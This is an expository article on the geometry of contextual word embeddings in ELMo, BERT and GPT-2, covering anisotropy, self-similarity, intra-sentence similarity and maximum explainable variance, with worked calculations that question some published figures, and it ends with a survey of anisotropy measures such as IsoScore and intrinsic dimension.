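# The geometry of contextual embeddings in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2: anisotropy, self-similarity and what they show

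## Word vectors, contextual models and the angle between vectors

A word embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a word so that a computer program can calculate with it. In a good set of embeddings, words used in similar ways have vectors that are close together. The best-known methods of the mid-2010s, word2vec and GloVe, learn one vector per word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. These vectors are called static embeddings because they stay the same in every sentence. From 2018, language models such as ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 produced contextual embeddings, in which each occurrence of a word gets a new vector that depends on its context. Research on the geometry of contextual embeddings studies how these vectors are arranged in space, how widely the vectors of a single word scatter, and whether these patterns reveal anything about meaning or about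 the model.

Static embeddings are limited because all senses of a word share one vector. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann et al., 2018), which introduced ELMo, illustrates this with the word "play". Its nearest neighbours in GloVe include "game", "players", "football" and "multiplayer", which relate mostly to sport and hardly at all to theatre. ELMo's vectors distinguish the two senses. For "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder's spectacular play, the nearest other use was in a sentence about a ballplayer. For "play" in a sentence about an actress who signed for a Broadway play, it was in a sentence about actors and their roles.

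Peters and colleagues also tested ELMo beyond those two chosen examples. They averaged its vectors for each sense of each word in a hand-labelled corpus, then gave every new occurrence the sense whose average was nearest. ELMo's second layer had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100) of 69.0, and its first layer scored 67.4. Always picking the first sense in the dictionary scored 65.9. So the vectors do separate senses, but they beat a rule that ignores context by only a modest margin.

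### How the three models compute a vector

All three models split a text into tokens, give each token a starting vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a new vector for every token. A 12-layer model therefore produces 13 vectors for each occurrence of a word, counting the input as layer 0, and researchers usually study each layer separately.

The output softmax, at the top of the model, turns the last vector into a probability for each vocabulary item. The model first scores each item by taking the inner product of that vector with the item's row in a large matrix. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. Training adjusts the model to give the correct token a high probability. This objective has no term for the angles between vectors or how evenly they fill the space, so their arrangement is a by-product.

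ELMo, the oldest of the three models, builds the layer-0 vector of a word from its spelling, using filters that respond to short runs of characters, so that vector is the same in every sentence. Above layer 0 are two layers of LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. A forward LSTM predicts each token from those before it, and a backward LSTM predicts it from those after it. Each direction outputs 512 numbers per layer, and ELMo joins the two outputs end to end to form the token's vector at that layer. A residual connection adds the first layer's output to the second's, so the second layer only has to compute a change to the first layer's output.

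BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings context into each token's vector. For each token, it computes a weight for every token within view, using inner products between vectors derived from the two, and then takes a weighted sum of further vectors derived from those tokens. The second part is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Each part has a residual connection, which adds the part's output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it.

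Transformers also use layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the coordinates of a single vector to mean zero and variance one, then applies a learned scale and offset. Because it processes each vector separately, it does not in general remove a direction that all the vectors of a layer have in common. Vaswani and colleagues normalize after the addition, LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where Sublayer stands for either part of the layer, and BERT keeps that order. GPT-2 normalizes only the input to each part, which *NormFormer* (2021) writes as x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x)). GPT-2 therefore does not reset the length of the running sum x until a final normalization after the last layer.

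Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on two tasks. In the first, the training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to recover the original tokens from the words on both sides. In the second task, it judges whether one sentence really followed another. The base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Its vocabulary holds 30,000 WordPiece tokens, which are whole words for common words and fragments for rare ones. A rare word can therefore have several vectors, and getting a single vector means averaging them or choosing one. BERT's input vector is the sum of a vector for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to, so two occurrences of "dog" can differ a little even at layer 0.

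GPT-2 reads from left to right, so in "the bank of the river" its vector for "bank" cannot reflect the word "river", while BERT's can. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of Internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). GPT-2 uses the top-layer vector at each token to predict the next token, whereas BERT uses it to predict the token at the same position. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four model sizes and keeps the name GPT-2 for the largest, which has 48 layers. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compares ELMo and BERT with a 12-layer GPT-2, which corresponds to the smallest of the four. This model has 768 numbers per vector, like BERT, and a vocabulary of 50,257 subword tokens.

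### Cosine similarity and the shape of a cloud

A vector of 768 numbers is an arrow from the origin of a 768-dimensional space. The usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |x| is the length of x. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an inner product of 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling the length of either vector leaves this value unchanged, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. The output softmax, however, uses inner products, so a longer vector produces larger scores.

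Researchers first summarize a set of vectors by its mean vector, the coordinate-by-coordinate average. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean, and the sum of the variances of all coordinates measures the total spread. The first principal component is the direction in which the vectors spread most, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the earlier ones. In a cigar-shaped cloud of vectors, the first component is the long axis. The standard calculation subtracts the mean vector before finding the components. Without that step, a long mean vector appears as the first component, which then mostly reflects the average the vectors share rather than differences among them.

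For any set of vectors, the average square of each coordinate equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Summing over the coordinates shows that the average squared length of the vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus their total variance. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) applies this identity to contextual vectors.

A set of vectors is isotropic if it spreads evenly over all directions, and anisotropic if it does not. The most common test is the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen word occurrences, which should be 0 in the isotropic case. For two random vectors whose d coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) gives the cosine's distribution as approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/d when d is large. With d = 768, the standard deviation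 is about 0.036, so hardly any pair would have a cosine above 0.11 if the coordinates were independent. Ethayarajh found averages above zero in every layer of the three models except ELMo's input layer.

### What a shared mean does to every cosine

The simplest explanation is a long mean vector. Suppose that every vector in a layer is the sum of a fixed part m, the same for all, and a residual peculiar to that occurrence, and that the residuals are independent of each other and average to zero. Take two occurrences, x = m + r and y = m + s. Then

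x · y = |m|² + m · s + r · m + r · s

The last three terms average to zero, which leaves |m|². As for the lengths, the identity above gives an average squared length of |m|² + E|r|², where E stands for the average. If individual lengths stay close to that value, the product |x| |y| does too, and so

expected cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + E|r|²)

If the mean has length |m| = 3 and the residuals have length |r| = 1, the average cosine is about 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees between two randomly chosen words. If the mean is as long as the residuals, the average cosine is about 0.5. For the average to reach 0.99, the mean must be about ten times as long as the residuals. The approximation is less accurate when some vectors are much longer than others, because the cosine divides by the lengths of the two vectors being compared, not by the average length.

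Picturing these vectors as a narrow cone around m can mislead, because they can still differ from one another in many directions. In the example, each vector makes an angle of about 18 degrees with m if its residual is at right angles to m, but in 768 dimensions there are still 767 independent directions at right angles to m in which the residuals can vary. The shared part m also doesn't affect distances, because x − y equals r − s whatever m is.

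The shared vector m does compress the range of the cosines. If |m| = 3, |r| = |s| = 1, and both residuals are at right angles to m, the cosine of x and y is (9 + cos(r, s)) / 10. This is 0.8 when the residuals are opposite and 1 when they are identical, so all differences between occurrences fall within the top tenth of the scale from −1 to 1. Subtracting m from every vector restores the full range.

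The formula also shows that average cosine detects a direction the vectors share but can miss other kinds of unevenness. If vectors of equal length all lie along a single line, half pointing one way and half the other, their mean is zero and so is the average cosine of random pairs, even though the vectors point in only two directions.

### Skip-gram vectors already pointed one way

Some word vectors leaned in a common direction even before contextual models. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found this in the static vectors of skip-gram, the word2vec algorithm. For each word, skip-gram learns a word vector, which people use, and a context vector, which they normally discard. When two words occur near each other in the text, training pulls the word vector of the first towards the context vector of the second. It also pushes the word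 vector away from the context vectors of several randomly drawn words, called negative samples.

Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words from Wikipedia and sampled 400 of them, ranging from very frequent to rare. All 400 vectors had a large positive inner product with the mean vector, while the context vectors pointed the opposite way. For GloVe vectors, trained for comparison, the sign of the inner product with the mean depended on the word's frequency.

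Mimno and Thompson propose that the cause lies in the first steps of training. When all inner products are still near zero, each negative sample pushes about as hard as the one true neighbour pulls, so with five negative samples the pushes outweigh the pull five to one. The two sets of vectors then move into separate regions. Mimno and Thompson varied the number of negative samples from 1 to 15, with ten random starts for each setting, and found that the average inner product with the mean rose with the number of samples. Changing the size of the context window or the number of dimensions had much less effect. This is decent evidence because they varied the suspected cause and the effect changed with it. However, the result does not translate directly into average cosines. The average inner product of a set of vectors with its own mean is exactly |m|², the numerator of the formula above,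 while the cosine also depends on the residuals.

The lean seemed to matter surprisingly little. Mimno and Thompson subtracted the mean vector and compared the resulting similarity scores with human judgements on two standard lists of word pairs. The correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on one list and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on the other. Ethayarajh notes that other researchers got better results on several tasks by subtracting the mean from static vectors, so the question was not settled even for these older, simpler embeddings.

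The geometry of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 embeddings raises two questions. The first is how much a word's vectors depend on context, given that two unrelated words may already have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The second is whether the overall distribution of the vectors matters, either to how the model works or to people who use its vectors, or whether the direction the vectors share is a constant that can be ignored in both cases.

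## Three measures of how contextual a representation is, and what they found

The word "mouse" can refer to a rodent or a computer device. A model that processes the whole sentence could have one vector per sense and produce whichever one fits, or it could compute a vector so specific to the sentence that no two occurrences of "mouse" ever match. Ethayarajh uses this example to pose the question in his Stanford AI Lab summary of his 2019 paper.

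Most earlier analyses of contextual embeddings used probes, which are small linear models that predict some property of a word, such as its part of speech, from its vector. A successful probe shows that the vector contains information about the property, but not how much of the vector depends on context or how much would be lost by using one fixed vector per word. Ethayarajh instead measured how the vectors are arranged, by computing three statistics for each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2.

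### The definitions

Take a word w that occurs in n different sentences, and let x₁, …, xₙ be its vectors in one layer. Self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of different occurrences:

SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(xⱼ, xₖ)

If a layer doesn't use context, it gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and the word's self-similarity is 1. The more the vectors change from sentence to sentence, the lower the self-similarity.

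Low self-similarity leaves open what the context does to a word. It might pull all the words of a sentence towards a common point, or it might move each of them somewhere different. Intra-sentence similarity is meant to separate these cases. For a sentence s of n words with vectors y₁, …, yₙ and mean vector ȳ, it is the average cosine between each word and the mean:

IntraSim(s) = 1/n · Σᵢ cos(ȳ, yᵢ)

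If self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, the model incorporates context by making the vectors of words in the same sentence more alike. If both are low, each word gets a vector that is specific to the sentence but still distinct from its neighbours' vectors.

The last measure, maximum explainable variance (MEV), concerns replacement by a static vector. Place the n vectors of a word side by side in a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far the vectors extend along a series of directions at right angles to each other, in descending order. Then

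MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

Ethayarajh describes this measure as the share of the variance in a word's vectors that their first principal component explains, and as an upper bound on how well a static embedding could replace them. On this reading, 1 means a static vector would do just as well and 0 means it would be useless. Unlike a standard principal component calculation, the formula does not subtract the word's mean vector, which greatly affects the paper's best-known result.

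### Baselines for a crowded space

A self-similarity of 0.95 means little on its own. If random words have an average cosine of 0, the occurrences are nearly identical by comparison. If random words average 0.99, two occurrences of the word are less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts an anisotropy baseline from each measure, estimated separately for each layer. For self-similarity the adjusted value is

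SelfSim*(w) = SelfSim(w) − B, where B is the average of cos(x, y) over random word occurrences x and y

Intra-sentence similarity has the same baseline B, the average cosine between random words from different contexts. The baseline for MEV is the share of variance that the first principal component explains in a random set of word vectors. Ethayarajh estimated both the raw measures and the baselines from 1,000 randomly sampled word representations. The results below are adjusted values unless noted otherwise.

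The sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which systems score how close two sentences are in meaning. These datasets contain many words in several contexts. "Dog", for example, appears in a sentence about a panda dog on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five distinct contexts and sampled 500 sentences to measure intra-sentence similarity. Many of the paired sentences paraphrase each other, so some of a word's contexts must be nearly the same, which should inflate self-similarity.

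He used the released models without further training, and for BERT he chose the base version that distinguishes capital letters. He also included the input layers for comparison.

### What he found in the three models

The vectors of random words are most alike in GPT-2. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rises steeply, until two random words have vectors pointing in almost the same direction in layer 12. In BERT and ELMo the average also tends to rise with depth, though BERT's layer 11 is much more anisotropic than its layer 12.

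Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, repeated the measurement on 500,000 random token pairs from 128-token passages of Wikipedia text. They found a similar pattern, but the numbers were rather different. In GPT-2 the average fell from 0.61 in layer 2 to 0.46 in layer 8, then rose to 0.885 in layer 12. In BERT it was 0.51 in layer 11 and 0.37 in layer 12. Because a model's baseline can vary between samples, it has to be computed from the same sample as the words under study.

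Self-similarity falls with depth in all three models. It is 1 in ELMo's input layer and barely above the baseline in GPT-2's last layer, where Ethayarajh describes the representations as almost maximally context-specific. He compares this with image classifiers, whose lower layers respond to generic features such as edges and whose upper layers respond to features of particular classes. The upper layers of a language model help predict a word in a particular context, so it makes sense that their vectors would be more specific to that context. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) reports the same decline in BERT and in RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, although setting a few extreme coordinates to zero raised self-similarity.

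Surprisingly, the words with the lowest self-similarity include stopwords, the short grammatical words that occur everywhere. Across ELMo's layers, the five lowest were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to", none of which is a standard example of a word with many senses. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of a word's contexts drives the variation in its vectors more than its number of senses does, and that the models therefore do not just assign each word one of a few sense vectors. This leaves open whether a word like "the" is a fair test of how a model handles senses.

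Intra-sentence similarity changes differently across the layers of each model. In ELMo it rises in the upper layers, so the words of a sentence appear to converge as they become more contextual. In BERT it falls, except at layer 12, but stays above the baseline. The averages for ELMo and BERT exceed the baseline by more than 0.20 in all but one layer. In GPT-2 the similarity is close to the baseline in most layers and highest in the input layer, which uses no context. Ethayarajh regards the BERT and GPT-2 patterns as the more nuanced kind of contextualization, because two words do not become similar in meaning just by sharing a sentence. He leaves open whether the architecture causes the difference.

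The most often quoted figure is for MEV. After the baseline adjustment, the first principal component explained no more than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, on average, in any layer of any model. Ethayarajh reports that the averages for ELMo and BERT were below 5% even without the adjustment. GPT-2's unadjusted average was around 30% in layers 2 to 11, which he attributes to its extreme anisotropy. For many words, the unadjusted value was lower than the baseline.

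He draws two conclusions from these figures. The first, again, is that the models do not assign each word one of a small set of sense vectors. If a word had only k distinct vectors, they would span at most k directions, and the largest of the k shares would be at least 1/k, so a share under 5% would require more than 20 senses. The second is that static embeddings would be a poor replacement for contextual ones even in the best case.

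### Static vectors made from contextual ones

Ethayarajh made good static vectors despite the low MEV. He took the first principal component of each word's vectors in a given layer, used it as the word's static embedding, and compared it with GloVe and FastText, another widely used static method, on nine standard tests. The tests cover word similarity, analogies and relations between words, and sorting words into categories. Higher scores are better.

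| Test | GloVe | FastText | ELMo layer 1 | BERT layer 1 | BERT layer 12 | GPT-2 layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex999 | 0.194 | 0.239 | 0.276 | 0.315 | 0.233 | 0.174 |
| MEN | 0.216 | 0.239 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.082 | 0.012 |
| WS353 | 0.339 | 0.432 | 0.317 | 0.394 | 0.325 | 0.176 |
| RW | 0.127 | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.183 |
| Google analogies | 0.189 | 0.203 | 0.170 | 0.236 | 0.184 | 0.052 |
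| MSR analogies | 0.312 | 0.289 | 0.326 | 0.389 | 0.307 | 0.081 |
| SemEval-2012 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.114 | 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.033 |
| BLESS | 0.390 | 0.375 | 0.410 | 0.365 | 0.360 | 0.220 |
| AP | 0.308 | 0.291 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.184 |

BERT's layer 1 beats both GloVe and FastText on six of the nine tests. It loses to both on MEN and BLESS and falls between them on WS353. Vectors from lower layers generally do better than those from upper layers, and GPT-2's are by far the worst. Ethayarajh relates this to context-specificity, because the more a word's vectors depend on the sentence, the less well their first principal component summarizes the word. He also points to a practical use, since a table of static vectors needs far less memory and computing time than running BERT.

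These tests present words without a surrounding sentence, so they compare one kind of static vector with another and cannot show how much a static vector loses compared with a contextual one. For that, Ethayarajh relies on the three geometric measures. Some short calculations that are not in his paper show that each measure can mislead.

### Adjusted self-similarity has a moving ceiling

A cosine is at most 1, so adjusted self-similarity is at most 1 minus the baseline, which is close to zero in a very anisotropic layer. Suppose a word has a raw self-similarity of 0.97 in a layer with a baseline of 0.95, and 0.52 in a layer with a baseline of 0.20. Its adjusted self-similarity is 0.02 in the first layer and 0.32 in the second, which is 16 times as high. Yet in both layers the raw value is 40% of the way from the baseline to 1 (0.02/0.05 and 0.32/0.80).

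The decomposition of a vector into a shared part and a residual shows why the 40% is the more meaningful number. Split the residual again, so that each vector is the sum of a part m common to the whole layer, a part u that belongs to the word, and a part r that belongs to the occurrence. Assume that the parts are at right angles on average and that all vectors are about equally long, and write M, U and R for the average squared lengths of the three parts. Then

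random pair of words: B ≈ M / (M + U + R)

two occurrences of one word: SelfSim ≈ (M + U) / (M + U + R)

adjusted self-similarity ≈ U / (M + U + R)

Subtracting the baseline removes M from the numerator but leaves it in the denominator. A long shared part therefore still shrinks the result. Dividing by the available room, 1 − B, removes it completely:

(SelfSim − B) / (1 − B) ≈ U / (U + R)

This is the share of the spread around the layer's mean that is due to the word rather than its context. Subtracting the mean vector from every vector before computing cosines gives approximately the same number.

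The ceilings vary widely between real layers. Each value in the table is 1 minus a random-pair cosine that Timkey and van Schijndel measured.

| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Highest possible adjusted self-similarity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, input | 0.066 | 0.934 |
| BERT, layer 6 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 0.630 |
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 0.612 | 0.388 |
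| GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.461 | 0.539 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.115 |

In GPT-2's last layer, the adjusted value could not exceed 0.115 even if every word had exactly the same vector in every sentence. In Ethayarajh's own data, the baseline is closer to 1, so the maximum is even lower. The finding that this layer is almost maximally context-specific is therefore close to automatic, because any model with such a baseline would give the same result regardless of how context affected its vectors.

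Part of the decline in BERT could come from the ceiling too. If a word's adjusted self-similarity stayed at 40% of the available range, it would still fall from 0.37 at the input to 0.20 at layer 11. The decline in GPT-2's middle layers is harder to explain this way. If Timkey and van Schijndel's baselines carry over to other text, the ceiling rises between layers 2 and 8, so it cannot cause a fall in adjusted self-similarity there. Vectors probably do become more context-dependent with depth, but adjusted values are a poor measure of how much and a bad basis for ranking the three models.

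### Random words also exceed the intra-sentence baseline

Intra-sentence similarity compares each word's vector with the mean of the word vectors in its sentence, while its baseline compares the vectors of pairs of words. These quantities differ even when the words are unrelated.

Take n vectors of length 1, with the same cosine c between every pair. The inner product of any one of them with their mean is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n: the vector contributes 1 with itself and c with each of the others. The squared length of the mean comes to the same amount. Dividing the inner product by the length of the mean gives

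IntraSim = √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

For ten random words with a pairwise cosine c of 0.2, the formula gives √0.28, or about 0.53. Subtracting the baseline of 0.2 leaves an adjusted intra-sentence similarity of 0.33, even though the words are unrelated. This happens for two reasons. First, each vector is part of the mean it is compared with, which matters most in short sentences. Second, averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to individual words, so the mean is closer to their shared direction than the individual vectors are. The second effect persists in long sentences, where the formula approaches √c, which is larger than c for any c between 0 and 1.

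This puts the main result for BERT in doubt. In Timkey and van Schijndel's data, the random-pair cosines of BERT's layers run from 0.07 to 0.51. With those cosines, the formula gives random sets of 10 to 30 words an adjusted value between about 0.22 and 0.34. Ethayarajh reports values above 0.20 for nearly every layer of BERT and ELMo, so these values do not show that words in the same sentence are more alike than random words.

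The trend across BERT's layers is suspect for the same reason. For ten unrelated words, the excess over the baseline would be 0.33 at the input, 0.28 in layer 6, 0.24 in layer 11 and 0.29 in layer 12. This decline and final rise resemble the pattern that Ethayarajh interprets as BERT's words becoming less similar while keeping some resemblance. The measure therefore gives no clear evidence of whether the sentence affects BERT's vectors, though it would be strange if it had no effect.

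ELMo's rising values are stronger evidence. In its input layer, the average cosine between random pairs of words, c, is near 0, and ten unrelated words would score 0.32. As c grows, the score minus c for such words peaks at 0.34 and then declines. Rising anisotropy alone could therefore add only about 0.02, and any larger increase must come from words in the same sentence growing more alike.

GPT-2's intra-sentence similarity is, by contrast, unexpectedly low. If random pairs of words have a cosine of 0.6, ten unrelated words with vectors of equal length would have an intra-sentence similarity of 0.8, but Ethayarajh found values roughly equal to the random-pair baseline. Ten such words would have a similarity of 0.6 only if their pairwise cosine were about 0.29, which would make words in the same sentence much less alike than random words. A more plausible explanation is that the vectors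 differ in length, since one very long vector pulls the sentence mean towards itself and away from all the other words. Whatever the cause, a value at the baseline doesn't mean that words in a GPT-2 sentence are exactly as similar as random pairs.

An easy remedy would be to build artificial sentences of the same lengths as the real ones, using random words from different contexts, and compute their intra-sentence similarity. One could then subtract that value from the intra-sentence similarity of the real sentences, and both would be computed the same way.

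### The 5% figure does not follow from the formula

The formula for MEV leads to a much higher number than 5%. The quantity σ₁² is the largest total that the squared inner products of the vectors with a single direction can reach. The direction of the word's mean vector m is one candidate, and the total along it is at least n|m|². The sum of all the σᵢ² equals n times the average squared length of the vectors, E|x|². So for any set of vectors

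MEV ≥ |m|² / E|x|²

If all the vectors have length 1, the right-hand side can be written in terms of self-similarity:

MEV ≥ SelfSim + (1 − SelfSim)/n

MEV then cannot fall below the word's raw self-similarity. For example, ten vectors with a self-similarity of 0.5 must have an MEV of at least 0.55.

In ELMo's input layer, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so one direction accounts for all of its vectors and its maximum explainable variance (MEV) is exactly 1. The summary for the Stanford AI Lab also interprets an MEV of 1 as no contextualization. The average MEV therefore cannot be below 5% in all layers of ELMo.

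Data from Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, give an independent estimate for BERT. They collected 224,970 token vectors from its last layer, over 4,000 sentences. In their units, the average squared length was 0.2857 and the average inner product of two different tokens was 0.1100, a ratio of 0.385. The MEV formula would therefore give about 39% for a large random set of tokens, close to the average cosine of 0.37 that Timkey and van Schijndel found for the same layer. Occurrences of a single word are more alike than random tokens, so their value should normally be higher still, but Ethayarajh reports a raw average under 5%.

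The most likely explanation is that he computed variance about the mean, subtracting the word's mean vector from each of its vectors before finding the principal components. Haket and Daniels (2024) did this explicitly in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*. They used the last layer of the larger version of BERT to study 24 words from recordings of British conversation, many of them words whose definitions philosophers want to improve. The centred MEV was 0.06 for "duty", 0.09 for "planet" and 0.06 for "marriage", while the adjusted self-similarities of these words were 0.17, 0.29 and 0.31. With the uncentred formula, vectors of equal length could not have an MEV below their self-similarity, so centring accounts for the lower MEVs here.

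Centring may not fully explain the published figure, however. After the mean is removed, n vectors span at most n − 1 directions, so the largest share of the variance is at least 1/(n − 1). A word with five contexts, the minimum in Ethayarajh's data, therefore cannot score below 25%, and a score under 5% requires at least 22 contexts. If the number of words with at least k contexts falls in proportion to 1/k, as Zipf's law roughly implies, these minimum scores average 12.5% over all words with five or more contexts. An average under 5% would then be possible only if the sample consisted mostly of frequent words. Subtracting a baseline could also lower the average that far, but Ethayarajh reports the same figure for the unadjusted values, so it is still not fully explained.

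### Would a static vector be a poor replacement?

If the 5% refers to variance about the mean, it cannot support the claim about replacement. The static vector that gives the smallest average squared error for a word is the mean of its contextual vectors, and variance about the mean is the error that remains after this replacement. How that variance divides among directions does not determine its size.

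Centred MEV can be higher for a word that a static vector fits badly than for one it fits well, as two invented words show. The first has a mean vector of length 3 and residuals of length 1, spread evenly across all 768 dimensions. Its mean captures 90% of the average squared length, so a static vector would be a good substitute, but its centred MEV is close to 1/768, or about 0.1%, given enough occurrences. The second word has two equally common senses, each with a fixed vector of length 1, at right angles to each other. Its mean captures only half of the average squared length, but its centred MEV is 100% because all the variation lies along the line between the two sense vectors.

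The argument about word senses is a little stronger. With centring, k fixed sense vectors span at most k − 1 directions, so a word that scores under 5% must have at least 22 different vectors. This rules out a model that picks each vector from a short list, but not one that picks a sense vector and then adjusts it slightly for the sentence. A word with one sense and slight, evenly spread adjustments would have a very low centred MEV, like the first invented word.

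The success of the static vectors made from BERT is also easier to understand if the mean was left in, because the first principal component of a word's vectors would then probably point almost exactly along their mean. The mean is a more plausible source for vectors that beat GloVe than a direction with less than 5% of the word's variation. Wang and colleagues compared the average of random tokens from BERT's last layer with their first principal component, without subtracting the mean of the tokens, and found a cosine of 0.9992 on average and never below 0.99. They did subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates, but this leaves the direction common to the tokens in place. They also show that the first component must point along the average if all the tokens have about the same squared length and all pairs have about the same positive inner product. The occurrences of one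 word probably meet this condition at least as well as random tokens do.

Self-similarity gives a better estimate of how much a static vector keeps. Under the decomposition above, the word's share of the spread around the layer's mean is (SelfSim − B)/(1 − B), which is at least as large as the adjusted self-similarity. For the three words in Haket and Daniels, that share is therefore at least 17%, 29% and 31%, about three to five times their centred MEV. If the true shares are not far above these minimums, most of the variation in BERT's last layer depends on context for these words, and a static vector would be a rough substitute. However, these words are not typical, because philosophers picked them as contested, and the static share should be larger in lower layers.

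These shares don't measure how much performance on a task would drop with static vectors, because a task may depend on a small part of the vector. The ELMo sense test by Peters and colleagues gives one indication. A static vector can only give each word one sense, and ELMo's contextual vectors beat the rule of always picking the dictionary's first sense by about three points.

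## Ways of measuring anisotropy, and where current models stand

Papers use the word anisotropy for several quantities. One is the average cosine between random pairs of vectors, used above as the baseline for self-similarity, which mainly reflects how far the cloud of vectors is from the origin. Other measures subtract the mean vector first and describe only the shape of the cloud. The two kinds of measure can give opposite results for the same layer.

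### Measures that depend on where the cloud sits

For N vectors x₁, …, x_N from one layer,

average cosine = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In practice, researchers estimate it from several thousand random pairs. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, also compute the mean-norm ratio, where x̄ is the mean vector:

mean-norm ratio = |x̄| / (average of |xᵢ|)

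This ratio is 0 when the vectors cancel out and 1 when they all point the same way. If all the vectors are equally long, its square equals the average cosine, apart from a small contribution from pairing each vector with itself. The squared ratio is also close to the average cosine in real models. Across the layers of CodeLlama, one of the three code models that Diera and colleagues studied, the average cosine runs from 0.74 to 0.97 and the ratio from 0.85 to 0.99. Squaring 0.85 and 0.99 gives 0.72 and 0.98, so the ratio adds very little information to the average cosine.

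Work on static embeddings often used the partition score, which Mu and Viswanath introduced. It is built on a sum over all the vectors, computed for a direction c of length 1:

Z(c) = Σᵢ exp(c · xᵢ)

partition score = smallest Z(c) / largest Z(c)

In practice, c ranges over the singular vectors of the data, computed without subtracting the mean. If the vectors are spread evenly, Z(c) is about the same in every direction and the score is near 1. If they have a large mean, Z(c) is much larger in the direction of the mean than perpendicular to it, and the score falls towards 0. The exponential also makes the score depend on the vectors' scale. Shrinking all the vectors towards the origin brings every exponent close to 0 and the score close to 1, however the vectors are distributed.

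### Measures of shape

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, define anisotropy as the share of variance that lies along the first principal component:

anisotropy(X) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

The σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of vectors after subtracting the mean. The formula is the same as for maximum explainable variance, but it is applied to a whole layer instead of one word, with explicit centring. In d dimensions, the value ranges from 1/d, for perfectly even variance, to 1. It does not show how the rest of the variance is distributed. A related measure is the number of components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 98%.

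IsoScore takes all the components into account. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, define a distribution as isotropic if it has the same variance in every direction. Their procedure rotates the cloud onto its principal components and lists the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along them. It rescales this list to length √d, measures its distance from a list of ones, and converts the distance into a score between 0 and 1. Written out, most of the algebra cancels, leaving

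k = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1)

The quantity k, also called the participation ratio, is an effective number of dimensions. If the variance is equal in five directions and zero in all others, k is 5. In a nine-dimensional space, the IsoScore is then 0.5.

A single strong direction lowers this score drastically. If one component of a 768-dimensional cloud holds half the variance and the other 767 share the rest evenly, k is about 4 and the IsoScore is 0.004. Rudman and colleagues found scores below 0.18 for every contextual model they tested. One component with just 8% of the variance would bring a 768-dimensional cloud down to 0.17, even if the others shared the rest evenly. A low IsoScore is therefore poor evidence that a model leaves most of its dimensions unused.

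Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates it takes to locate a point within the cloud. A crumpled sheet of paper extends in three directions, but two coordinates are enough to find any spot on it. Razzhigaev and colleagues and *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) both estimate intrinsic dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours. If these are at distances r₁ and r₂, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ should follow the distribution

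F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−D)

where D is the intrinsic dimension and F(μ) is the share of points whose ratio is at most μ. In one dimension, half the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, the halfway mark is a ratio of only 1.07. The estimate comes from fitting a straight line to −log(1 − F(μ)) against log μ, whose slope is D.

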